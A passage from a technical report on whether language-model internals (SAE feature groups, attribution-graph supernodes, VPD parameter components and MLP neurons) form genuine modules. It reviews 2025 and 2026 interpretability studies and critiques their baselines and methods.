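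The groups may also reflect the topics of the text more than the workings of the network. Suppose half of the documents are code and half are English. Features A and B never fire on English, and each fires on a random half of the code documents, independently of the other. Each fires on 25% of all documents, and both fire on 12.5%. Their phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables that Li and colleagues used, is (0.125 − 0.0625)/(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.33. Among the code documents alone it is zero, so the correlation comes entirely from the mixture of documents. One could test for this by shuffling the firing patterns within each topic.

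Several graphs from 2026 also rely on firing patterns:

- *Anatomy of Post-Training* links SAE features by how much the firing of one reveals about the firing of the other. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) keeps the strongest 1% of pairs, runs Leiden and discards groups of fewer than four features, which leaves 814 clusters. The 1% rule fixes the density of the graph in advance. In a dictionary of 10,000 features, for example, it would give each feature about 100 neighbours whatever the network did.
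- *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) groups features from several layers by their activity on a set of sentences, with a penalty for joining features from distant layers. The penalty makes groups of neighbouring layers more likely from the start.
- Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, built a graph from a biology textbook, linking features that fire in the same sentence, paragraph, subchapter or chapter. Material from the same chapter fell in the same region of the graph. However, they had first filtered the features, partly by whether a feature was concentrated in particular chapters, so some of this structure comes from the filter.

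Simpler descriptions can group SAE features by token type as well as graphs do. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) described each of 2,048 SAE features from GPT-2 Small by a graph of the tokens that appear near its strong activations. The researchers clustered the features by graph similarity and checked whether each cluster contained one type of token, such as punctuation or letters. The clusters were 76.0% pure, compared with 75.4% for clusters based on feature direction and 85.4% for clusters based on a plain count of tokens. The count had an advantage because the researchers also used each feature's most frequent tokens to assign its type.

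### Components that change the answer

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, went further by intervening on groups of features that fire together. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and public SAEs of its residual stream, which have 16,384 features per layer. Their method builds a graph for one prompt:

1. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active at any token of the prompt.
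2. Link two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Drop features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, because they are too general, and then drop features without links.
4. Split the graph into connected components, which are sets of features that one can reach from each other along the links.

These components have an n-cut of 0 only because the method deletes every link with a correlation of 0.9 or less, so the graph is not evidence of modularity. Its links are also a poor guide to interaction. Two features that fire only on the same single token of the prompt have a correlation of exactly 1, even if neither affects the other.

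A component may also have few distinct parts, because the residual stream carries information forward and SAEs at successive layers can detect the same property repeatedly. Winnicki and colleagues mention 2024 work by Balcells and colleagues that found such pass-through patterns in graphs of adjacent layers. In Deng and colleagues' results, eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, and some spanned nearly all the layers. We would expect this if the stream simply carried the identity of the word "China" forward.

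The interventions are better evidence. The researchers prompted the model for a fact about one of 10 countries (capital, currency or language), a translation of one of 11 words into Spanish, French or German, or one of five transformations of eight verbs, such as the past tense. It answered every prompt correctly. For most prompts, two or three components had a much larger effect than the others when the researchers set their features to zero. Without the component for China, the model's top answer for China's capital changed from Beijing (97%) to Madrid (39%), followed by other capitals. Without the component for capital cities, the model's top answers were words such as "the" and "China".

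The researchers chose the components for each concept and relation partly by hand. They could not rely on the published feature descriptions, because no component from the prompts about Spain had a description mentioning Spain. For countries and translations, they kept the features that recurred across prompts, or combined several components. For verbs, they used the components found for each prompt.

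They then tried to steer the model to a different answer by setting the components for the concept in the question to zero and amplifying those for another concept. The questions were worded differently from the prompts that had produced the components. For example, when they replaced the China components with the Nigeria components in a question about China's main language, the model answered "English". The table shows how often steering produced the intended answer.

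| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Results for country facts were similar in the larger Gemma-2-9B (93%, 97% and 92%). Steering with only the single most influential feature gave 83%, 83% and 75% in the smaller model, so that feature accounts for most of the effect, though the rest of each component contributes. Steering towards antonyms and the past tense never worked, and steering towards synonyms almost never did. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle such broad relations.

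They also checked whether removing components reduced accuracy on unrelated questions, which is closer to a test of modularity. Removing the components for one country fact left accuracy at 100% on other country facts, 100% on verbs and 93% on translation. Removing translation components lowered accuracy on other translations to 83% and did not affect the other two tasks. But removing verb components lowered accuracy to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions. The components for different country facts are therefore largely separable, but the verb components are not specific to verbs.

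The method worked much worse with transcoders. The researchers repeated the translation experiment with Gemma-2-2B's transcoders, lowered the correlation threshold to 0.7 and skipped the filter for general features. This gave very large, overlapping components, so they kept only the features unique to each language. They found components that affected the answer for only seven of the eleven words, and changing the language succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 98% with SAEs.

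For some prompts, they could remove essentially all of the most active transcoder features without changing the answer. They attribute this at least partly to the error term, the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. It may also happen because a transcoder describes only what one MLP adds to the residual stream. An SAE of the residual stream describes everything in it, including what attention heads have written, so changing its features at every layer gives much more control over the model. If so, the SAE components show where the model stores information about China and capital cities, but not which parts of the network compute with it.

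### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph measures how features affect one another on a single prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe the usual construction in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The researcher replaces each MLP with its transcoder, runs the prompt and records which features are active, then fixes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on this prompt. This makes each feature's input a sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error terms, and each contribution becomes an edge. The edge weights are exact under these conditions, but they omit any effect a feature has by changing the attention patterns.

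In *Sparse feature circuits* (2025), Marks and colleagues had already automated a similar search. They linked SAE features across layers by their estimated causal effect on a behaviour such as subject-verb agreement. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues describe the resulting circuits as concise, editable explanations of narrow tasks. Such a circuit contains the features that matter for one task, but it isn't necessarily a module, because those features may also be strongly linked to many others that matter for other tasks.

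Attribution graphs are usually too large to read. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features. Researchers therefore group features with similar meanings into supernodes by hand, which can take an hour or two per graph. In a well-known example, the model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has a Texas supernode between a Dallas supernode and the supernodes that promote "Austin".

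A supernode groups features that resemble each other, and the edges of interest run between supernodes, so a supernode is not a module in the sense of this report. For example, two features for Texas in the same layer belong in the same supernode even though they cannot affect each other. A supernode is more like a single variable that the dictionary has spread over several features. A module would be a set of such variables that mostly affect one another.

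### Automatic supernodes

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the language model GPT-5 mini descriptions of transcoder features and asked it to group them into supernodes. The method ignores the graph's edges and the layer and token at which each feature is active, so it groups features only by meaning. They compared its groups with human ones on 15 graphs from Gemma-2-2B. Another language model was given a description of a supernode and had to pick out the texts that activate the supernode's features, a task on which guessing scores 50%. It scored 82% to 84% for the automatic groups, 82% for the human groups and 55% for random ones.

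The method found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Removing that supernode lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activity raised it. On arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to capture the known steps of the computation.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped the nodes of a graph by what they do, not by their descriptions. The nodes were MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, although the method works on any kind of node. For each neuron, they measured how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. Two neurons count as similar only if they match on both, and spectral clustering then forms the groups.

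Their groups were more even in size than those from standard clustering methods and rarely mixed neurons with opposite effects, but they were not clearly separated. The silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1, compares how similar each member is to its own group and to the nearest other group. It was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, so many neurons lay near the border between groups. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups by hand.

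Birardi and Paulo used interventions to compare supernodes with several baselines. Their method runs each feature on four or five extra prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, then assigns it one of four roles, such as detecting a word or promoting an answer. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. For the Dallas prompt, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, which carried 53% of the influence from input to output. The human-made version had 21 features in five supernodes, which carried 30%.

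To swap one entity for another, they suppressed the source's supernodes and amplified the target's. They compared this with intervening on randomly chosen features, matched in number and layer, and on the features with the most influence in the graph. The table shows how often the model's continuation contained the target answer.

| Question | Pairs | Supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
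|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The supernode figures are for the best of seven combinations, with a search for the best strength. With all the supernodes and a fixed strength, the success rate for state capitals was only about 31%. The random features got the same search over strengths and the best of three draws, so the search can't explain the gap between them and the supernodes. In a separate test with Dallas as the target, the automatic supernodes worked for 40 of the other 49 states and the human ones for 38. Shuffling the names of the human supernodes reduced their successes to zero, which shows that the assignment of features to groups matters.

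The random baseline is also a reason not to rely on ablation alone. In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the supernodes did, without moving the model towards the target. An ablation that removes the right answer may therefore show only that the model is fragile. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in the Qwen-3 models, which had to choose between "a" and "an" before a word such as "accountant". Amplifying the features for the coming word helped the models choose "an", while amplifying random features did not, but ablating random features sometimes hurt performance.

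### Do the groups hold across prompts?

A module should be recognisable across prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that the circuits a model uses for the same task overlap little when the prompts follow different templates. It concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because the number of possible templates is effectively unlimited.

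How stable a circuit looks depends heavily on the size of its units. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits varied widely from example to example. But when they built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of a circuit's components recurred in at least half of the task's circuits. Many tasks share these large units, so a coarse grouping can look stable without being meaningful.

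*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which features contribute to a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as toxicity from a model's activations. The graphs for 100 prompts differed in some parts, but the features that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This supports a shared core, though a random feature is a weak baseline because most features are absent from most prompts.

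*Circuit-Diff* (2026) looks for such a core by asking about one fact in several phrasings. It drops features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings and pools the scores of the rest with a power mean:

pooled score = (average of scoreᵖ)^(1/p)

Suppose one feature scores 4 on one of four phrasings and 0 on the others, while another scores 1 on all four. Both average 1. With p = ½, their pooled scores are 0.25 and 1, so the consistent feature ranks higher. With p = 2, the scores are 2 and 1, and the order reverses. Which features appear to be part of the core therefore depends on p.

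Several methods produce consistent groups because they filter out inconsistent features. Deng and colleagues kept only features shared across prompts for countries and translations, and Birardi and Paulo discarded features whose role was unstable across the extra prompts. Their successful interventions show that the remaining features matter, but not how much of the computation on a new prompt those features cover. Deng and colleagues steered successfully with a different wording, which is better evidence that their groups generalise, at least for simple facts.

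### Feature splitting

The features depend on dictionary size. Birardi and Paulo describe feature splitting, a 2024 finding by Templeton and colleagues in which one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A feature for Texas might split into features for Texas in sport, in politics and in addresses.

Splitting can create apparent modules without any change to the network. Suppose a small dictionary has ten orthogonal features, so a graph that links features with similar directions has no edges. If a larger dictionary splits each feature into ten with nearly the same direction, the graph has ten separate, tightly linked groups and a Q of 0.9. If edges are based on features firing together, splitting might instead hide a group. The three Texas features would rarely fire on the same token, so they would have few links, although the network treats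 them almost identically. Supernodes correct for some of this splitting by regrouping the pieces.

The links found between features also depend on how the SAE chooses which features to activate. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) links a specific feature, such as one for dogs, to a general one, such as one for animals, if the general feature fires at least 90% of the time when the specific one does. For one type of SAE, MP-SAE, the resulting graph is normally empty. MP-SAE tends not to activate features with similar directions together, so the links disappear even if the network represents both concepts. Transcoder features pose a related problem, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many of them are copies of single neurons or close to combinations of a few neurons.

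Even with a fixed dictionary, the number of groups may be unclear. When Birardi and Paulo clustered their features without using the four roles, three standard methods gave estimates of 8, 10 and 13 groups.

### The reconstruction error

No dictionary reproduces a network's activations exactly, and the network may use what the dictionary leaves out. Attribution graphs include the missing part as error nodes, which have edges to later features but no interpretation. Graphs based only on when features fire or on their directions omit this part.

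Omitting the error can make a network look more modular than it is. Suppose feature A₁ feeds A₂, feature B₁ feeds B₂, and A₂ also affects B₁ through something the dictionary doesn't capture. Without the error, the graph has two separate chains and a Q of 0.5. Adding an error node between A₂ and B₁, with all edges of equal weight, joins them into a single chain of five nodes, whose best Q is 0.22. The 27% success rate with transcoders suggests that such missing links could matter in real models.

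Interventions can also hide the problem. When Deng and colleagues changed an SAE's features, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which also removed the reconstruction error. Some of the shift they measured after an ablation may have come from this replacement. The replacement can't explain why two or three components stood out, since they made the same kind of replacement for every component.

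### Comparisons with chance

The studies differ in what they used as a baseline, and few of the baselines test modularity.

| Study | Baseline | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Shuffled group labels, random directions | Whether firing and direction agree by chance |
| *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* | Gap statistic, which uses data without clusters | Whether the groups are tighter than in unstructured data |
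| Deng and colleagues | Single most influential feature | Whether a group steers better than one feature |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Random active features | Whether any change of this size has the same effect |
| Patel and colleagues | Random groups from the same graph | Whether the members share a meaning |
| Birardi and Paulo | Random features matched by number and layer, the most influential features, shuffled names | Whether the choice and grouping of features matter |
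| *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* | How often a random feature appears | Whether some features recur across prompts |

None of these baselines is a graph with its edges shuffled between layers, which is the comparison needed to interpret a modularity score. The results suggest that groups of features can share a meaning and change a model's answers, especially on simple facts, but they don't show that the features within a group interact more with each other than with the rest of the network.

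Repeating the procedures on untrained networks would be another useful test. Birardi and Paulo cite 2025 work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs got similar automatic interpretability scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights. Readable groups could therefore come partly from the text and the SAE. This objection applies especially to Patel and colleagues' scores, which measure how well a language model can describe a group. It applies less to the swaps, because amplifying a few features with the right names could not steer a network to the capital of Texas if the network had never learned it.

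## Can the parameters themselves be split into modules?

LIB directions and the features of SAEs and transcoders all describe a network's activations rather than the weights that compute them. A transcoder also replaces an MLP with a different, sparser function, so a graph of its features may describe the substitute better than the original network. Parameter decomposition instead writes the weights as a sum of pieces, each of which should do one small part of the computation. Any combination of these pieces is still a valid set of weights for the original architecture.

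### More pieces than rows

The basic piece is a parameter subcomponent, a rank-one matrix u vᵀ, where u and v are vectors. It adds u to the output, scaled by the dot product of v and the input.

Take the layer from earlier that represents three features in two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart. The matrix that maps the features to the neurons has these directions as its columns:

W = [[1, −0.5, −0.5], [0, 0.87, −0.87]]

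Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, gives at most two pieces here because W has only two rows. Each piece mixes several features. But W is the sum of three rank-one matrices, each of which keeps one column of W and is zero elsewhere. If only feature 1 is present, we can delete the matrices for features 2 and 3 without changing the result. Parameter decomposition can handle superposition because it allows more pieces than rows.

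W can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, most of them uninformative. Splitting W row by row, for example, gives one piece for each neuron, and both pieces are polysemantic. So the method needs criteria for choosing among the possible sums.

### Four requirements

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published in April 2026, sets four requirements.

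The pieces must sum to the network's weights. The learned pieces usually leave a small remainder in each matrix, so the method keeps it as an extra piece and penalises its size.

A second network predicts a causal importance g for each piece at each token. If g is 0, removing the piece should leave the model's output unchanged, and if g is 1, the whole piece is necessary. Training penalises high importances so that few pieces are necessary for any one input.

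It must be possible to remove the unnecessary pieces in any combination, fully or partly. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole, and one with an importance of 0.95 can shrink by up to 5%. The output should stay close to the original for every choice of r. Nobody can test them all, so the method draws some at random and uses an optimiser to search for others that do the most damage. This search gives the method its name, adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

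Removing all the unnecessary pieces at once would be a much weaker test. Suppose piece A adds 1 to an output and piece B subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the network is using both. A decomposition could also pass the weaker test by having a separate piece for every training input, each built to reproduce the right output for that input alone. Such a decomposition would reveal nothing about the network, and it would fail the stricter test because restoring some of the other pieces ruins the output.

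Finally, each piece should be simple. A rank-one matrix can still serve two unrelated computations, so VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece matters. The penalty is roughly s·log₂(1 + s) for a piece that matters on s tokens. A piece that matters on 500 tokens has a penalty of about 4,480, while two pieces that matter on 250 tokens each have a combined penalty of about 3,990, so splitting the piece lowers the total penalty.

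These requirements come close to functional modularity, tested separately on every input. They also let us combine explanations. If one set of pieces reproduces the output on input 1 and another set does so on input 2, the two sets together should reproduce the outputs on both inputs.

The requirements also still hold after many of the harmless weight changes discussed earlier. If we rotate the residual stream or rescale a neuron, we can make the same change to every piece, and the new pieces have the right sum and the same effects when removed. Layers are an exception because a computation spread over two layers may count as more complex than the same computation in one layer, as Braun and colleagues pointed out in their 2025 paper on the first version.

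### What the 2025 versions recovered

That first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. Each of its pieces was a full set of weights for the whole network, and it used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered. Braun and colleagues tested it on three kinds of toy network. In one, which stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, APD recovered each feature's direction almost exactly, but the recovered vectors were about 6% too short on average. In another, 50 neurons computed 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), and APD found a piece for each function. It also did so when the neurons were split between two layers, though more of the pieces then mixed two functions. APD used a lot of memory because every piece was as large as the network. Its results also depended on careful tuning, particularly of how many pieces could be active.

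In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which uses rank-one pieces, learned importances and random partial removal. It recovered the 40 features with the right directions and lengths, and it worked on a three-layer network that computed 102 functions with 51 neurons, where APD had struggled. The two methods disagreed about one toy network's matrix from its 50 neurons to the output. APD had split this matrix into about 100 pieces, one for each function, while SPD found 50 pieces that were active together on every input, which amounts to one large piece. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen setting, but they had been unsure of the right answer beforehand, so this result is weaker evidence for SPD than the others. Results on the multi-layer networks also varied with the random seed.

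In these toy networks, the researchers could see which rank-one pieces belonged together. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then applied SPD to a toy transformer with induction heads and to GPT-2 Small. According to the VPD paper, the GPT-2 experiment covered a single layer and did not test the decomposition against removals chosen to be damaging.

### A whole language model

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not its embeddings. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. An average token needed 205 of those in use, or 2.1%.

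This sparsity reduces accuracy. The original model's loss was 2.71. With only the subcomponents that VPD marked as important, the loss was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The other subcomponents also could not be safely removed in every combination. When the optimiser searched for a damaging combination for 20 steps, the predictions shifted by a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 0.83. With 160 steps the divergence was 25, so the output no longer resembled the original model's.

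Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. VPD raised the loss less than ordinary transcoders with the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting parts. It also did better than cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders train on each layer's activations. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did better. In one setting, transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

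However, those transcoders did poorly outside the conditions they were trained in. Some had trained on the original model's activations and others on activations that earlier transcoders had altered. Using the first group under the second group's conditions raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5, and the reverse raised it by 1.6 to 2.2. They had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors. VPD's loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. The comparison is therefore better evidence that VPD reproduces the MLPs' own computation than that it gives the shortest description. VPD also avoided feature splitting, since the number of subcomponents in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000 when the number allowed increased eightfold.

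The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders. In the test, a language model saw several texts that activated a piece and one that did not, and had to pick out the odd one. Decomposing the same model with several random seeds gave different pieces, though. When the researchers matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 for untrained pieces and 0.81 for ordinary transcoders. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, its modules may not be unique either.

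### Computations that cross attention heads

Most attention subcomponents in the second layer had weight in several heads. This is weak evidence that the heads share a computation, since a subcomponent can have weight in a head without doing anything useful there. The researchers tested the two largest subcomponents in the matrices that determine where tokens attend. Both were important on nearly every token, and together they favoured attention to recent tokens. Removing one of them, a query subcomponent, sharply reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect.

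Another pair worked mostly in one head. One piece responded to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and the other to the word "it". Together they made the verb attend back to "it", sometimes to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Some graphs use whole attention heads as nodes, such as the one of GPT-2's 144 heads. If one computation uses several heads and each head takes part in several computations, grouping heads has the same problem as grouping polysemantic neurons.

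### Small circuits and a hand edit

A circuit is much larger if it must keep working whichever other subcomponents are removed. For the text "The princess lost", the model gave the next word "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six subcomponents and removing all the others at once raised the probability to 0.895, but removing only certain combinations of the others could push it below 0.0005. The six therefore look like a small module only when nothing else in the network is running. A search for a circuit that could withstand such removals kept 150 subcomponents, 95 of which reappeared at the same positions in the circuit for "The prince lost".

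The researchers also edited the model using a subcomponent that was important almost only on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the direction it writes with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small learned changes to a weight matrix, to do the same. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit but disturbed other text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The edit shows that the subcomponent has the function its label suggests and can be changed without much effect elsewhere. The researchers say they chose this example because it suited the method, so it doesn't show that most functions are as easy to isolate.

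### Grouping subcomponents by description length

Each subcomponent lies in a single matrix, but a mechanism may need several matrices. VPD's final step therefore groups subcomponents into larger parameter components. It follows the principle of minimum description length, which favours the grouping that takes the least information to describe. The quantity to minimise is

L = sum over groups of sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

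Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which at least one member of group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in group i. Each time the network uses a group, the total increases by log₂ k bits to identify the group, plus α for each subcomponent in it.

Larger groups save on names but force us to describe idle pieces. Suppose that there are 1,024 groups, so a name costs 10 bits, and that two subcomponents each matter on 100 tokens. Separately, they cost 2 × 100 × (10 + α) = 2,000 + 200α. If we treat the cost of a name as fixed, merging them has these effects:

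| Tokens on which both matter | Tokens on which either matters | Cost after merging | Merging pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 + 200α | Always |
| 50 | 150 | 1,500 + 300α | α is below 5 |
| 0 | 200 | 2,000 + 400α | Never |

A high α thus gives many small groups whose members are nearly always used together, and a low α fewer, larger ones. The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges a pair, choosing at random among the few merges that give the shortest description so that it doesn't get stuck. Once one group is left, it goes back to the point where merging stopped shortening the description.

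This objective measures joint use but has no term for how strongly the pieces are connected, so it can group pieces that never affect each other. A group is therefore not necessarily a module. Joint use is still more informative here than in graphs of features that fire together, because a piece counts as used only if the output depends on it.

The algorithm can also miss modules because it compares importances only at the same token. An induction head has to match the current token with an earlier one, so its query and key pieces may never be important at the same position, and the algorithm would then have no basis for grouping them. The researchers also did not tune α carefully.

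They rarely used the groups in their own analyses because single subcomponents were usually interpretable without them. This is little evidence about larger modules, because each subcomponent could have a clear role while interacting with hundreds of others. The princess example suggests this, since even one pronoun took 150 subcomponents, although many of them may be used for choosing pronouns in general. To find out whether the subcomponents form modules, someone would have to build a graph of their interactions over many inputs and compare its clusters with those of shuffled graphs.

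### Size, cost and sparse use

A 67-million-parameter model is very small by 2026 standards, and two papers from later that year target larger ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites weight matrices as units that read from and write to few places, and extracts circuits from models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) ties the pieces to directions in activation space to make the decomposition more scalable. Scaling VPD itself takes a lot of compute. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

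The results also depend on which removals count as fair. Suppose 100 idle circuits each add noise of +0.01 or −0.01 to an output. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a total of about 0.1. But removing only the circuits with negative noise leaves about 0.5, which may make the idle circuits seem to matter. The VPD researchers therefore don't want perfect robustness. When they evaluate a decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same removals for every text in a batch, so that it can't fit them to the noise on a single text. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

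Finally, parameter decomposition assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. If both inputs to the two-chain network with mixed hidden neurons are always present, its first weight matrix needs two rank-one pieces, and both are necessary on every input, however we choose them. The split that separates the chains therefore scores no better than any other. If each input were usually absent, the right split would score better, because it would need only one piece whenever only one input was present. A comment on the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues concedes that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer that were all in use on every token. LIB, which found no modules in language models, did best on features that are always relevant, so the two methods have nearly opposite weaknesses.

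## Are neurons a better unit than superposition suggested?

Researchers use subspaces, interaction bases, sparse dictionaries and parameter components on the assumption that a single neuron mixes too many features to be a useful unit. Each alternative has drawbacks, such as a dictionary's reconstruction error or the compute VPD needs. In 2026, several groups tested the assumption by studying MLP neurons again with better attribution methods, and found them more usable than most researchers had expected. If neurons are good enough, researchers can search for modules using the parts a network already has.

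### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) tested neurons on subject-verb agreement, using a benchmark from Marks and colleagues' work on SAE circuits. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the start of a sentence such as "The parents" and should prefer "are" to "is". Harder examples put another noun near the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The researchers chose the circuit using 300 pairs of sentences whose correct verb forms differ, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

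They measured m, the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation. Two fractions describe the result:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the intact model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the intact model − m with nothing)

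"With nothing" means that every unit is set to its average value. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. If m is 5 in the intact model, 1 with nothing and 4.6 with only the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9.

Earlier comparisons found much smaller circuits with SAE features than with neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute part of this gap to where researchers had measured the neurons. Those researchers had usually used the MLP's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. This vector is written in the residual stream's coordinates, which are not a privileged basis, and each coordinate mixes thousands of neurons. Using the neurons' activations, before the final weight matrix, made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

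The rest of the gap came from integrated gradients, which is noisy in deep networks and here took ten backward passes. Arora and colleagues replaced it with relevance patching (RelP), which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a sentence. Freeze the attention patterns, the denominators of the normalisation layers and the σ(x) factor in the activation function x·σ(x) at their values on this sentence.
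2. Wherever the network still multiplies two varying quantities, as gated MLPs do, halve the gradient.
3. Run one backward pass to get the gradient of m with respect to every neuron's activation.
4. Multiply each gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences of the pair.

The halving splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors, as integrated gradients do, instead of giving each factor full credit. The researchers used the frozen network only to help choose the neurons, and they tested every circuit in the original network.

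With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, as good as SAE circuits of similar size. Neurons also did well when the researchers had only one sentence from each pair and used the neuron's whole activation in step 4.

This is a narrow test, because the sentences come from four templates and the ablations leave the attention heads intact. The circuits are also sparse in neurons but not in connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, an average of about 100 outgoing edges per neuron. LIB's graphs of GPT-2 Small were about as dense. The neurons might still fall into groups, since a dense graph can be modular, but Arora and colleagues did not look for groups in this graph.

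They did group neurons by hand for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced a circuit of 257 neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the supernodes that other researchers had found with transcoders in a different model. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. Changing one neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. However, the hand-picked neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit, so the example shows only that some neurons have clear roles.

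### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons work this well, what do transcoders add? Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares neurons with 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

The models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is

a = σ(g) · u

where g and u measure the input along two directions and σ is the activation function. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron adds either its output direction or the opposite one to the residual stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two features, one for each sign. When the activation is large, g is positive and a is close to g · u. Inputs along the sum of the two directions then make a positive, and inputs along the gate direction minus the other make it negative. This gives each signed neuron one direction that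 it reads and one that it writes. To make the activations sparse, the researchers keep only the strongest 50 or so in each layer and set the rest to zero.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features make up 5.9% to 37.1% of the dictionary. But they fire more than ten times as often as other features, so they account for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. A graph of transcoder features in these layers is therefore largely a graph of neurons. The early layers of Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, have almost no neuron features.

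Features that reflect the network should reappear if one trains the transcoder again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed, and counted the features with a close match in the other run.

| Dictionary size | Features that recur | Neuron features | Neuron features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
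| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

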